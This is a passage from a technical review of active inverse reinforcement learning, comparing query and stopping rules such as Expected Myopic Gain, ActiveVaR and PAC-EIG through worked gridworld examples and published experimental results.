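No value of $\beta$ helps much if the expert's errors follow a different pattern. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of an expert who looks only four steps ahead and walks to a small nearby reward because a larger one is out of sight. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that the small reward is nearly as good as the large one. In the paper's simulations, using the wrong model of the expert impaired inference far more than the irrationality itself did. Ghosal and colleagues found that a fitted $\beta$ still helped under systematic biases. The two results are compatible because a lower $\beta$ makes the learner less confident in a wrong conclusion, which helps in bounding value loss, but does not let the learner account for what the expert could not see.

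### The prior

Brown and Niekum used a uniform prior and left other priors to future work. The range of a uniform prior can greatly affect the VaR. Before any demonstrations, a prior for $m$ that is uniform between $-5$ and $-1$ gives the detour a VaR of 0.51. If the designer extends the range to between $-20$ and $-1$, the 95% point moves to $m = -1.95$. The detour is optimal there, so the VaR falls to zero. The wider range adds only harsher penalties, none of which make the detour worse, but the policy now appears to carry no risk.

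Some demonstrations can quickly remove this dependence on the prior. With $\beta = 1$, if the expert wades once, the VaR becomes 0.63 under both priors, because an expert facing very harsh penalties would almost never wade. If the expert instead takes the detour once, the VaR becomes 0.32 under the narrow prior and stays at zero under the wide one. A designer with few demonstrations can compute the bound under several reasonable priors and report the highest. This takes little extra computation when the same samples can be reweighted, but someone still has to decide which priors are reasonable.

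### Coverage for a particular true reward

A 95% posterior probability is an average over rewards, weighted by the posterior, so the bound need not hold in 95% of repetitions for every true reward. The newer guarantee of Bajgar and colleagues for the apprentice policy is also a probability under the reward posterior, with $\beta$ assumed known.

The difference usually shrinks as the number of demonstrations grows if the demonstrations identify the loss, as they do for a Boltzmann-rational expert with a known $\beta$. It can persist when some of the loss remains unidentified, which happens if the expert never makes mistakes, if the learner never sees the expert in some states, or if the policy will run in a different environment.

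Suppose an expert always acts optimally and always wades. The learner can infer only that $m$ is above $-1.71$. If it also knows that $m$ can't be positive and started with a uniform prior, its posterior is uniform between $-1.71$ and 0. Under this posterior, the loss of a hand-written policy that takes the detour is uniform between 0 and 1.71, and its 95% quantile, used as the bound, is 1.62. If the true value is $m = -1$, the loss is 0.71 and the bound always holds. If it is $m = -0.05$, the loss is 1.66 and the bound fails, however many demonstrations the learner sees. The coverage is either 100% or zero for each true reward, and is 95% only when averaged over the posterior.

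Econometricians know this problem well. Moon and Schorfheide (2012), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, showed that in large samples, the most probable region of a Bayesian posterior leaves out part of the set of parameter values consistent with the data, while frequentist confidence sets extend slightly beyond that set. *Semiparametric Bayesian Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2022) gives the same warning for models of people making a series of choices over time, which are closely related to IRL.

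The usual response is to make the probability statement about the whole identified set rather than a point within it. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) reviews several ways to do this, all of which put the prior only on what the data can identify, here the expert's choice probabilities. *Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function* (2012) shows that a credible set for the identified set has correct frequentist coverage in large samples, because the prior on the unidentified part no longer affects the result.

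For the hand-written policy, the learner would report the largest loss consistent with the expert's behaviour, which is 1.71 instead of 1.62. Like the feature-count bound, this is a worst-case bound, but it covers only rewards that could explain the expert's behaviour. The extra caution raises the reported loss only slightly here because $m$ can't be positive. If the allowed rewards had no upper limit, the largest loss would also be unlimited.

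## Choosing questions by the value at stake

Uncertainty about the best action can put little value at stake, as in the six-cell grid when $m$ is close to $-1.71$. If $m$ is equally likely to be $-1.70$ or $-1.72$, the two routes are equally likely to be best, but choosing the wrong one lowers the value by only 0.01.

The cost of an error also depends on how often the agent has the chance to make it. Define the *immediate regret* of a policy $\pi$ in state $s$ as

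$$\ell_R(s) = V^*_R(s) - Q^*_R(s,\pi(s)),$$

the value lost by following $\pi$ for one step and acting optimally afterwards. The total loss from $s$ is this amount plus the discounted loss from the next state. Applying the same split at every later step gives

$$L(\pi,R) = \sum_s \nu^\pi(s)\,\ell_R(s), \qquad \nu^\pi(s) = \sum_t \gamma^t P(S_t = s).$$

The weight $\nu^\pi(s)$ is the discounted occupancy of $s$, which measures how often the policy visits $s$, counting later visits less. Suppose the agent reaches another junction in one run in a hundred, after ten moves, and a wrong turn there lowers the return from that point by 100. If the two turns are equally likely to be best, the junction adds $0.5 \times 100 \times 0.01 \times 0.9^{10} = 0.17$ to the expected loss. The coin toss at the start adds 0.005, although the entropy of the best action is 1 bit in both places.

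Cohn, Durfee and Singh (2011), in *Comparing Action-Query Strategies in Semi-Autonomous Agents*, raised two objections to the rule of Lopes and colleagues. An agent may rarely reach some states, and a wrong action can be catastrophic in one state but harmless in another.

### Expected Myopic Gain

Their own rule, Expected Myopic Gain (EMG), scores a question by how much the answer should improve the apprentice policy. For each answer $a$ that the expert might give about state $s$, the learner updates the reward posterior, finds the best policy $\pi_a$ for the new posterior, and compares it with the current policy $\pi$. It then averages over the answers:

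$$\mathrm{EMG}(s) = \sum_a P(a \mid s, D)\left[V^{\pi_a}_{\bar R_a} - V^{\pi}_{\bar R_a}\right],$$

where $\bar R_a$ is the posterior mean reward after answer $a$. The mean reward is enough because the value of a fixed policy is linear in the rewards. Both values start from the agent's current state, so a state that the agent can't reach matters only if an answer there says something about states that it can.

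The score also equals the expected reduction in value loss. Asking a question doesn't change the average return that an optimal policy would earn, so any increase in the apprentice's average return reduces its expected loss by the same amount.

In the six-cell grid with $\beta = 1$ and $m$ equally likely to be $-1$ or $-3$, the apprentice takes the detour and expects to lose 0.36. If the expert moves down at the start, the apprentice still takes the detour and gains nothing. If the expert wades, which has a probability of 0.44, the mean of $m$ rises from $-2$ to $-1.49$. Wading is then worth 7.51, and the apprentice gains 0.22 by switching to it. The question's score is the expected gain, 0.10, and the expected loss falls to 0.26.

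"Myopic" means that the score ignores later questions, so the learner may have no basis for choosing what to ask. Suppose the probability of $m = -1$ is only 0.2. Seeing the expert wade once raises the mean of $m$ to $-2.13$, so the apprentice takes the detour whatever the expert does. This question scores zero, as do questions about the other cells, even though two wades in a row would change the policy. Planning a whole sequence of questions would avoid this, but Cohn and colleagues regard such planning as intractable.

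Cohn and colleagues compared EMG with random questions and with the version of Lopes and colleagues' rule that uses the optimal policy for each candidate reward. They used a 21×21 grid with two regions, each giving off either reward or penalty. The learner had 2,500 candidate rewards, which differed in the regions' positions and signs, and the simulated expert was optimal. EMG did best on the first question at every discount factor, as theory predicts for a single question. Over five questions, the results depended on the discount factor.

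| Discount factor | Result over five questions |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | EMG clearly ahead throughout, the Lopes rule about as good as random |
| 0.9 | EMG ahead on questions 2 to 4 |
| 0.99 | A smaller gap, with the Lopes rule ahead on questions 4 and 5 |
| 0.999 | EMG ahead again |

With a discount factor of 0.2, only rewards near the start matter, so EMG favours questions that teach the agent how to behave there. At 0.999, the agent collects so much reward around the goal that crossing a puddle on the way hardly matters, so EMG favours questions about the goal region. At 0.99, the learner had no such feature to exploit. The large relative advantage at 0.2 is small in absolute terms, because the loss was below 0.001 before the first question.

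EMG takes much more computation, since it has to compute a new policy for every possible answer. In a simulated driving task with 1,000 candidate rewards, scoring one question with the Lopes rule was about 200 times faster. The task had infinitely many states, so each learner chose the best of a random sample of questions. When Cohn and colleagues limited the time for choosing a question, the Lopes rule found a good one sooner but didn't benefit from more time. EMG overtook it at about three seconds on 2011 hardware.

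A hybrid of the two rules matched or beat both at every time limit. It ranked 16 random questions with the Lopes rule, then scored them in that order with EMG until time ran out. With about two seconds to choose each of several questions, the Lopes rule choosing from 400 candidates beat EMG choosing from 2. The hybrid used the Lopes rule to cut 16 candidates to 2 and EMG to choose between them. It beat both rules and took only 4% longer than EMG alone.

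In a two-page abstract with the same title, Cohn and colleagues report that EMG with 16 candidates beat the Lopes rule with 1,024. EMG needed more computation, since scoring 16 candidates with it takes about as long as scoring 3,200 with the Lopes rule. But the result shows that searching more candidates for uncertain states is a poor substitute for measuring value.

### ActiveVaR

Brown, Cui and Niekum proposed ActiveVaR, a rule that needs less computation, in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their learner takes the optimal policy for the most probable reward as its apprentice policy $\pi$. For every state $s$ and every sampled reward $R$, it computes the loss from that state, $V^*_R(s) - V^\pi_R(s)$. It then asks about the state whose loss has the highest value-at-risk, usually at $\alpha = 0.95$. The learner doesn't have to consider hypothetical answers, and the sampler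 has already computed the optimal values, so the learner only has to evaluate one policy under each sampled reward.

In an example with coloured cells, ActiveVaR and the Lopes rule both selected a start cell in the bottom right corner after one demonstration that ended in a green cell. For the second question, the Lopes rule selected another cell next to a blue one, while ActiveVaR selected a cell next to a yellow one. An agent starting anywhere on the right-hand side has to cross blue, so learning more about blue would not improve its route from there.

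In 8×8 grids with 48 random features, ActiveVaR reduced the loss faster than either the Lopes rule or random questions. Brown, Cui and Niekum also tried another kind of question, in which the learner shows an eight-step trajectory and the expert marks the good and bad parts. *Active Reward Learning from Critiques* (Cui and Niekum, 2018) had introduced these questions with a rule called ARC, which selects the trajectory with the highest expected information gain about the reward. ARC is slow because it needs two MCMC runs for every state-action pair in every candidate trajectory.

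Per question, ARC lost less value than ActiveVaR. But each round took ARC 866 seconds and ActiveVaR 0.01 seconds. (Random selection took 0.0015 seconds, so the timings evidently leave out the posterior sampling that every method needs. The ratio is nearly five orders of magnitude, although the paper's conclusion claims only three.)

ActiveVaR beat random selection only slightly on these critique questions. Brown, Cui and Niekum attribute this to the dense features, which made almost any trajectory informative. The margin was much larger in a grid with sparse rewards and few informative starting cells. In a similar grid with a barrier, random selection needed 3.45 times as many demonstrations to bring the worst-case loss below 0.01. They built these grids to bring out the difference, so this figure is not an estimate of the typical advantage.

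They also applied the rule to a robot that learns where to put a vase or a spoon on a cluttered table. The learner generated 50 random table layouts and asked about the one with the highest 0.95-VaR, measuring loss as the distance from the right position. Over 100 simulated trials for each object, it made smaller errors than when it asked about layouts chosen at random.

Because ActiveVaR uses a quantile, it can fail in a way that resembles the jail. Suppose every action in state $s$ leads to A or B with equal probability. In each of A and B, independently, the apprentice has a 4% chance of choosing wrongly and losing 100. At $\alpha = 0.95$, both A and B score zero. From $s$, the chance of some loss is $1 - 0.96^2 \approx 7.8\%$, which exceeds 5%, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ the score of $s$ is $0.9 \times 50 = 45$. The learner asks about $s$, learns nothing because all the actions there are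 equally good, and asks again.

Conditional VaR would avoid this. It is 80 in both A and B, and at most $0.9 \times 80 = 72$ in $s$. Asking for a whole trajectory also works, since the expert's path from $s$ continues through A or B.

### PAC-EIG

Bajgar and colleagues want to guarantee that a policy is probably approximately correct (PAC), meaning that its loss is below $\epsilon$ with posterior probability of at least $1-\delta$. They used information gain to choose questions because they considered the more natural approach, choosing the question that most reduces the expected loss, to require too much computation. The learner would have to update the posterior and solve for a new policy for each sampled reward and each possible trajectory.

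Information gain about the total loss doesn't work for choosing questions, as an example from the paper shows. One action in a state returns 0, and the other two return 50 and $-100$ in an unknown order. An apprentice that maximises expected return takes the 0, because each of the others averages $-25$. Its loss is then 50 in either order, so a question scores zero, even though the answer would raise the return from 0 to 50.

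The solution is to compare the apprentice's action with each alternative separately. Let

$$\ell_R(s,a) = \max\{0,\; Q^*_R(s,a) - Q^*_R(s,\pi(s))\}$$

be the regret relative to action $a$. In the example, the regret relative to either unknown action is 0 or 50, so there is something to learn. PAC-EIG sorts each of these regrets into one of three categories:

$$E_{s,a} = \begin{cases} \text{correct} & \text{if } \ell_R(s,a) = 0,\\ \text{approximately correct} & \text{if } 0 < \ell_R(s,a) < (1-\gamma)\epsilon,\\ \text{not correct} & \text{if } \ell_R(s,a) \ge (1-\gamma)\epsilon. \end{cases}$$

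The factor $1-\gamma$ appears because losing $(1-\gamma)\epsilon$ at every step forever adds up to a loss of $\epsilon$. If no action in any state is "not correct", the total loss is below $\epsilon$.

The score of a question is the expected information gain $I(\tau; E \mid s_0, D)$, where $\tau$ is the expert's trajectory from the starting state $s_0$ and $E$ is the full list of categories for all states and actions. To estimate it, the learner:

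1. draws $M$ samples of the optimal Q-values from the posterior and works out the list $E^{(i)}$ for each;
2. simulates an expert trajectory $\tau^{(i)}$ from $s_0$ for each sample;
3. finds $p(a \mid s, E^{(i)})$ by averaging the expert's action probabilities over all samples that share the same list, and multiplies these along the trajectory to get $p(\tau^{(i)} \mid E^{(i)}, s_0)$;
4. computes

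$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left[\log p(\tau^{(i)} \mid E^{(i)}, s_0) - \log p(\tau^{(i)} \mid s_0)\right].$$

The multiplication in step 3 is exact only for a question about a single action, because within a group of samples the expert's early moves are evidence about its later ones. Suppose a group has two samples, and one gives each of two moves a probability of 0.6 while the other gives each 0.9. The pair of moves then has probability $(0.36 + 0.81)/2 = 0.585$, but multiplying the averages gives $0.75^2 = 0.5625$.

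Groups can also be too small. Twenty undecided, independent comparisons give about a million possible lists, so nearly every one of a few hundred samples has its own list. Averaging over a group of one returns that sample's own action probabilities. The estimate is then the same as for Reward-EIG, which scores the expected information gain about the reward itself, $I(\tau; R \mid s_0, D)$. Bajgar and colleagues recommend Reward-EIG when the aim is to learn the reward.

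Both scores work for trajectories as well as single actions. In their 2024 experiments with Reward-EIG, Bajgar and colleagues found that the learner gained more information from a whole trajectory than from one action. But it gained more from the same number of single actions than from trajectories if it could choose a separate state for each action. Whether trajectories or single actions are better depends on how much of the expert's time each takes.

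PAC-EIG counts errors in every state equally, including those the apprentice never visits. The weighted version, $\nu$PAC-EIG, replaces each regret with $\nu^\pi(s)\,\ell_R(s,a)$, which restores the weights used in the formula for the total loss, and keeps the same thresholds. But "approximately correct" then no longer implies a loss below $\epsilon$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, 100 states could each contribute just under $(1-\gamma)\epsilon$, for a total of almost $10\epsilon$. The learner has to check the posterior distribution of the total loss separately.

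### A guarantee of eventual success

For the unweighted rule, Bajgar and colleagues prove a bound on the expected number of questions in four steps. The learner uses an apprentice policy only to choose questions. This policy takes the action most likely to be optimal in each state, so in the example with returns of 50 and $-100$, it would gamble on one of the two.

1. Suppose no policy meets the PAC criterion yet. The apprentice then loses at least $\epsilon$ with probability greater than $\delta$. Whenever it does, its immediate regret is at least $(1-\gamma)\epsilon$ in some state, so at least one of the $|\mathcal{S}|$ states has a regret that large with probability $\delta/|\mathcal{S}|$ or more.
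2. In that state, some alternative action beats the apprentice's by at least $(1-\gamma)\epsilon$ with probability $\delta/(|\mathcal{S}|(|\mathcal{A}|-1))$ or more. The apprentice's own action is optimal with probability at least $1/|\mathcal{A}|$, because it is the likeliest of $|\mathcal{A}|$ candidates.
3. A Boltzmann-rational expert behaves differently in the two cases. If the apprentice's action is optimal, the expert takes it at least as often as the alternative. If the alternative is better by $(1-\gamma)\epsilon$, the expert takes the alternative at least $e^{\beta(1-\gamma)\epsilon}$ times as often. The answer therefore provides at least

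$$\mathrm{EIG}_{\min} = \frac{\delta\left(1-e^{-\beta(1-\gamma)\epsilon}\right)^2}{4|\mathcal{A}|^2(|\mathcal{A}|-1)^3|\mathcal{S}|}$$

nats of information.

4. Across all possible apprentice policies there are $|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|(|\mathcal{A}|-1)$ variables with three values each, so their entropy is at most $\log 3$ times that number. Dividing this by the minimum gain per question bounds the expected number of questions:

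$$\frac{4\log 3\;|\mathcal{A}|^3(|\mathcal{A}|-1)^4|\mathcal{S}|^2}{\delta\left(1-e^{-\beta(1-\gamma)\epsilon}\right)^2}.$$

With 64 states, 4 actions, $\beta = 2$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\epsilon = \delta = 0.1$, the entropy is at most 844 nats and the guaranteed gain is $3.5 \times 10^{-10}$ nats per question. The bound is about $2.4 \times 10^{12}$ questions, which would take 75,000 years to ask at one per second.

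The figure of $2.4 \times 10^{12}$ partly reflects a real difficulty. At these settings, an alternative may be better by only 0.01, and the expert then picks it only 2% more often. With two actions, distinguishing a 50.5% preference from a 49.5% one takes about 27,000 answers, allowing a 5% chance of error either way. Repeating that in all 64 states would take about 1.7 million answers, and several times as many with four actions. The rest of the figure is due to slack in the proof.

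Bajgar and colleagues do not claim that the bound is tight. It is useful because it rules out getting stuck, as a learner can in the jail, but it does not help in deciding how much of an expert's time to book. It assumes an exact score, which the sampled estimate only approximates.

In 2013, Melo and Lopes bounded the number of questions needed for an expert with a fixed error rate, so the paper's claim to give the first guarantee for active IRL with noisy experts is too broad. Their bound is far smaller, but it requires a finite list of candidate rewards that includes the true one. The newer result allows any prior and bounds the value loss instead of the chance of picking the wrong candidate.

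### Two decisions in a row

Bajgar and colleagues use a small example to criticise ActiveVaR. In the ±2 state, one action gives a reward of 2 and the other $-2$. Both lead to the ±10 state, where one action gives 10 and the other $-10$, and either action ends the task. The learner knows these amounts but not which action gives which. The agent is equally likely to start in either state.

Any apprentice expects a return of 0 from both states. The optimal policy earns $2 + 10\gamma$ from the ±2 state and 10 from the ±10 state, so the expected loss is $\frac12(2 + 10\gamma) + \frac12(10) = 6 + 5\gamma$. (The paper prints $6 + 10\gamma$.) If the expert's answers are reliable, one question changes the loss as follows.

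| Question | Expected loss afterwards | With $\gamma = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | $6 + 5\gamma$ | 10.5 |
| About the ±2 state | $5 + 5\gamma$ | 9.5 |
| About the ±10 state | 1 | 1 |

The ±10 state is clearly the one to ask about, but a learner using ActiveVaR asks about the ±2 state whenever $\gamma$ exceeds 0.8. From the ±2 state the loss is 0, 4, $20\gamma$ or $4 + 20\gamma$ with equal probability, so its 95% quantile is $4 + 20\gamma$. From the ±10 state the loss is 0 or 20, and the quantile is 20. Bajgar and colleagues give the scores as $2 + 10\gamma$ and 10, which are the mean losses. These are exactly half the quantiles, so the threshold is the same. They call the example robust to the choice of quantile, which is true for quantiles above 0.75. Between 0.5 and 0.75, the ±2 state scores only $20\gamma$, and the learner asks about the ±10 state.

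The mistake delays the important question by one step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the score of the ±2 state falls to 18 after the first answer, and the learner then asks about the ±10 state. The delay grows with the number of small decisions that come before the important one. If three ±2 states in a row lead to the ±10 state, their scores are 25.4, 23.8 and 22, and the learner asks about all three before the ±10 state.

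ActiveVaR makes this mistake because its score for a state includes errors that happen later. Bajgar and colleagues suggest using immediate regret instead, and the table compares the scores at $\gamma = 0.9$.

| Query rule | ±2 state | ±10 state | The learner asks about |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMG | 1 | 9.5 | the ±10 state |
| ActiveVaR | 22 | 20 | the ±2 state |
| 95% quantile of immediate regret | 4 | 20 | the ±10 state |
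| PAC-EIG or Reward-EIG | 1 bit | 1 bit | either |

Bajgar and colleagues' definition of PAC-EIG doesn't support their claim that it would select the ±10 state if $\epsilon$ were large enough. A large $\epsilon$ changes an error in the ±2 state from "not correct" to "approximately correct", but the learner is still unsure whether its action there is correct or approximately correct, and that uncertainty is still 1 bit. With $\beta = 1$, the learner does prefer the ±10 state (1.00 bit against 0.87), but only because the expert makes fewer mistakes there.

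Merging "correct" with "approximately correct" would produce the behaviour described, but the proof needs "approximately correct" as a middle category to separate two clearly different kinds of expert behaviour. PAC-EIG also does not distinguish between errors above the threshold. When the threshold $(1-\gamma)\epsilon$ is 0.01, an action that loses 0.02 and one that loses 100 are both "not correct".

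### When learning the reward and learning the policy diverge

The main comparison of these rules used random grids in which every cell had its own unknown reward, mostly between $-10$ and 10. Bajgar and colleagues generated 16 instances of each kind of grid. The learner began without demonstrations and queried one state at a time.

In a 10×10 grid where the agent could start in only two cells, the weighted version of PAC-EIG did much better than the other rules. By question 50, its true loss was zero and its policy met the PAC criterion with $\epsilon = \delta = 0.1$. (The theoretical bound for the unweighted rule on this grid, with five actions and $\beta = 4$, is about $9 \times 10^{12}$ questions.) Reward-EIG and ActiveVaR were about equally good at reducing the entropy of the reward posterior, but both had higher value loss.

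Plain PAC-EIG did about as well as Reward-EIG and ActiveVaR, so Bajgar and colleagues attribute the difference to the weighting. The learner kept only 500 samples on this grid, and the resulting small groups of samples may also have made plain PAC-EIG resemble Reward-EIG. But small groups would probably have affected the weighted rule too, because random slips let the agent reach most cells occasionally.

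In an 8×8 grid where the agent could start anywhere, Reward-EIG, PAC-EIG and ActiveVaR had similar value loss and reward entropy, and all three did better than the Lopes rule and random questions. The two grids also differed in size and in $\beta$, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the starting cells. The comparison between plain and weighted PAC-EIG on the same grid is better evidence.

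Discounted occupancies add up to at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 here. With two starting cells, a good policy concentrates most of this total on a few of the 100 cells. Learning the rewards of distant cells then provides many bits of information but adds almost nothing to the policy's value, and a learner using Reward-EIG still asks about them. With uniform starts, the apprentice may have to act in any cell, so most of what it can learn about the reward also helps it act.

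The two kinds of information gain also perform similarly when the reward has only a few shared parameters. In the 6×6 grid with the jail, a question about any patch of mud informs the learner about all the mud, and both kinds did well. The two aims therefore differ most when a reward has many independent parameters and the apprentice needs only a few of them.

Even when reducing uncertainty about the reward and reducing policy loss mostly go together, progress on one poorly predicts progress on the other. In Cui and Niekum's illustrative 5×5 grid, the learner always asked the question with the highest information gain about the reward. Its second question reduced the entropy of the reward posterior from 231.6 to 159.9 but the policy loss only from 32% to 28%. Its fourth question reduced the entropy by only 1.3 but the loss from 24% to zero.

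There is less evidence outside gridworlds. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) report in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that their method for approximating the reward posterior performs well with both fixed demonstrations and active learning, on tasks including two Atari games and the simulated landing task Lunar Lander.

The 2025 comparison also left out EMG, which already accounts for the starting state, so it is unclear whether weighted PAC-EIG improves on this older rule. EMG would have been feasible for single actions, because an 8×8 grid with five actions has 320 question-answer pairs, and for each the learner would reweight its samples and solve one decision problem. Trajectories of five moves have 3,125 action sequences from every starting cell, and the main practical argument for an information score is that it avoids enumerating them.

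## Deciding when enough has been asked

A query rule always ranks some question first, even if no answer is worth the expert's time, so the learner needs a separate rule for stopping. Many methods, including Bajgar and colleagues', use a fixed budget. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the learner chooses environments in which to observe the expert. The offline version takes the number of rounds as an input and picks every environment before it sees a demonstration. A fixed budget is easy to plan, but it wastes expert time on easy tasks and can run out too early on hard ones.

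### Six rules on one decision

In the earlier example of a state with two actions, the learner's prior gives each reward a variance of 1, and $\beta = 1$. The learner can ask the expert to choose any number of times. Action 1 is better by 1 in one case and by only 0.05 in the other. The table gives the approximate number of answers after which each rule stops, if the expert chooses the actions in their expected proportions.

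| The learner stops when | Action 1 better by 1 | Action 1 better by 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| the variances of the two rewards add up to less than 0.9 | never | never |
| the entropy of the action probabilities (ten bins) is below 0.1 bits | 1,100 | 7,900 |
| the entropy of the best action is below 0.1 bits | 28 | 7,900 |
| the 95% quantile of the value loss is below 0.1 | 14 | 480 |
| the next answer is worth less than 0.01 bits of information | 70 | 70 |
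| the next answer's expected gain in value is less than its cost | 1 | 1 |

The variance rule never stops. In the first case, the entropy of the action probabilities falls slowly because the true probability, 0.73, is close to a bin edge at 0.7. The learner needs 1,100 answers to determine which side of the edge the probability is on, though the best action is clear long before then. In the second case, both entropy rules require thousands of answers to settle a choice worth 0.05.

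The loss quantile avoids this. After 480 answers there is still a 29% chance that the learner prefers the wrong action, but a 95% chance that any loss from its choice is less than 0.1.

The information rule stops after about seventy answers in both cases, because the expected information gain after $n$ answers is roughly $0.72/n$ bits, whatever the true difference. In the first case, that is five times as many answers as the loss quantile requires. In the second, the loss quantile is still 0.34 after seventy answers.

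### Weighing a question against its cost

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, proposed the information rule for a robot that shows a person two trajectories and asks which is better. Each question $Q$ has a cost $c(Q)$, such as the time it takes to answer. The robot asks the question with the highest expected information gain minus cost, and stops when that difference is negative for every question.

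They offer a proof, based on diminishing returns, that this is optimal. For a fixed list of questions, earlier answers can only reduce the expected information from later questions. So if no single question is informative enough to justify asking it now, no list of questions is either.

The argument fails when the robot can choose its second question based on the first answer. Suppose a user cares about either speed or noise and wants either more or less of it, with all four possibilities equally likely. Asking which one matters gives 1 bit, with a penalty of 1.1. Asking whether the user prefers fast or slow gives only 0.5 bits, because a user who doesn't care about speed answers at random, and the penalty is 0.6. The same is true of the question about noise. Each question on its own loses 0.1, so the robot stops. But if it asked which one matters and then asked about that one, it would gain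 2 bits with a total penalty of 1.7.

*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), a longer paper from the same group, acknowledges that information gain lacks this stronger kind of diminishing returns, called adaptive submodularity. It still repeats the stopping theorem with the same proof.

The experiments used simulated users on four control and robotics tasks. The researchers tuned the cost on 100 users so that questioning would end about when the learned reward stopped improving, then tested the rule on 100 others. The rule ended questioning close to the peak of total information gain minus total cost. Since the rule is designed to maximise that quantity, the result doesn't show how good the robot's policy was when questioning ended.

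Someone also has to decide how many bits of information justify a question, which is hard to do sensibly. Expected Myopic Gain (EMG), the expected improvement in the apprentice policy from one answer, is measured in units of reward, which are easier to compare with an expert's time. But a learner that uses EMG to decide when to stop can stop far too early, as the last row of the table shows.

With this symmetric prior, the apprentice prefers whichever action the expert has chosen more often. After the expert chooses action 1 once, a second answer can at most tie the count, which makes the two actions equally good in expectation. Switching would then gain nothing, so EMG is exactly zero and the learner stops, however little effort another question would take. The first answer has reduced the expected loss from 0.56 to 0.20, but there is still a 5% chance of losing more than about 1.24.

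Planning several questions together solves this problem when the task is small enough. For large $n$, the expected loss per choice after $n$ answers is about $0.56/n$. If the apprentice will face the choice 1,000 times and each answer reduces the reward by one unit, the total loss is about $564/n + n$. This is lowest at 24 answers, where it is about 48, compared with 202 for a learner that stops after one answer.

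### Demonstration sufficiency

Trinh and colleagues use the loss quantile. They call a set of demonstrations $D$ sufficient for a policy $\pi$ when

$$P\left(L(\pi,R) \le \varepsilon \mid D\right) \ge \alpha.$$

This is essentially the PAC condition of Bajgar and colleagues with $\alpha = 1-\delta$, except that Trinh and colleagues measure the loss on a relative scale. Their normalised value loss is

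$$\tilde L(\pi,R) = \frac{V^*_R - V^\pi_R}{V^*_R - V^{\mathrm{rand}}_R},$$

where $V^{\mathrm{rand}}_R$ is the value of a policy that picks every action with equal probability. An optimal policy scores 0 and the random policy scores 1. A threshold of $\varepsilon = 0.1$ therefore allows the apprentice to lose a tenth of what random behaviour would lose, and the designer can set it without knowing the units of reward.

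The learner repeats the following steps:

1. Collect one demonstration and update the reward posterior.
2. Find the most probable reward and take its optimal policy as the apprentice policy.
3. Sample rewards from the posterior, and for each one compute the optimal value, the apprentice's value and the random policy's value.
4. Calculate the normalised losses and use the order-statistic bound to get a value at or above their $\alpha$-quantile with 95% confidence.
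5. Stop if this value is at most $\varepsilon$.

Running the sampler again after every demonstration takes a lot of computation, which Trinh and colleagues list as a limitation.

The choice of policy in step 2 can also prolong the questioning. In the six-cell grid, suppose $m = -1$ has a probability of 0.55 and $m = -3$ has 0.45. The policy for the most probable reward wades, and its 95% loss quantile is 1.29. The detour loses at most 0.71 under either reward. If the designer accepts an unnormalised loss of 0.75, the learner could stop at once by choosing the detour, but it has to keep asking if it considers only the policy for the most probable reward. The definition of sufficiency allows any policy, so the learner could test several.

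### Improvement over a baseline

The second criterion is for a robot that already has a usable policy. The learner stops when it is confident that the new policy improves on this baseline by a chosen percentage:

$$\frac{V^\pi_R - V^{\mathrm{base}}_R}{V^{\mathrm{base}}_R}.$$

Here the learner needs a lower bound, so it uses the $(1-\alpha)$-quantile over the sampled rewards.

This percentage depends on the unidentified part of the reward. If the baseline is worth 10 and the new policy 12, the improvement is 20%. In an endless task with $\gamma = 0.9$, adding 1 to every reward raises both values by 10, and the improvement falls to 10%. The expert behaves identically in both cases, so no number of demonstrations can show which percentage is right.

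The formula also gives the wrong sign when values are negative. An improvement from $-10$ to $-5$ comes out as $-50\%$. Dividing by $V^*_R - V^{\mathrm{base}}_R$ instead would avoid both problems, though that denominator would be very small when the baseline is close to optimal.

### Results in four simulated tasks

Trinh and colleagues tested their rule on two tasks with discrete states and two with continuous states:

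- *Gridworld*, where each cell has one of four features and one cell is the goal.
- *Driving*, on an endless road with traffic and off-road patches on either side.
- *Lunar lander*, a standard simulation of landing a craft on the moon.
- *Lavaworld*, where a robot has to reach a goal smoothly without crossing a pit of lava.

The simulated expert gave demonstrations from randomly selected states. Each demonstration was one optimal action in the discrete tasks and a whole optimal trajectory in the continuous ones. The learner used $\alpha = 0.95$ and thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5.

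For comparison, Trinh and colleagues adapted two stopping rules from supervised learning. The convergence rule stops when the apprentice policy has stayed the same for $p$ demonstrations in a row. The validation rule holds out every $i$th demonstration and stops when the policy matches all the held-out actions. They tried $p$ from 1 to 5 and $i$ from 3 to 7, and compared their method with the best two settings of each rule.

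Accuracy here is the F1 score, which is 1 if the learner stops whenever its policy is good enough and never otherwise. In the discrete tasks, the loss bound scored close to 1 at every threshold and needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations than the validation rule. The convergence rule needed a median of 12% fewer demonstrations than the loss bound in those tasks, but its F1 score was much lower. A policy can stay the same simply because several demonstrations in a row were redundant.

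In the continuous tasks, the loss bound needed fewer demonstrations than either alternative. Many different rewards fitted the demonstrations in these tasks, so the most probable reward kept changing, and under the other two rules the learner kept requesting demonstrations. Over all tasks, the F1 scores of the loss bound and the validation rule did not differ significantly, so the loss bound's advantage over the validation rule was in the number of demonstrations.

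The percentage criterion had F1 scores between 0.95 and 1.00. In the discrete tasks, the scores fell as the required improvement rose from 20% to 60%, because the cautious lower bound made the learner continue when its policy was already good enough. The criterion used demonstrations from 67% of the states in the discrete tasks and about six demonstrations in the continuous ones, and Trinh and colleagues say the loss bound needed a similar amount. Two thirds of the states is a lot for a reward with only a few features, but the older guarantees require far more demonstrations. For a normalised loss of 0.1 in gridworld, the bound of Abbeel and Ng requires 1.6 million demonstrations and that of Syed and Schapire requires 3.7 million.

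When the learner used ActiveVaR to choose which states to ask about in the discrete tasks, it needed only 13% fewer states under either criterion, with no loss of accuracy.

### Results with people

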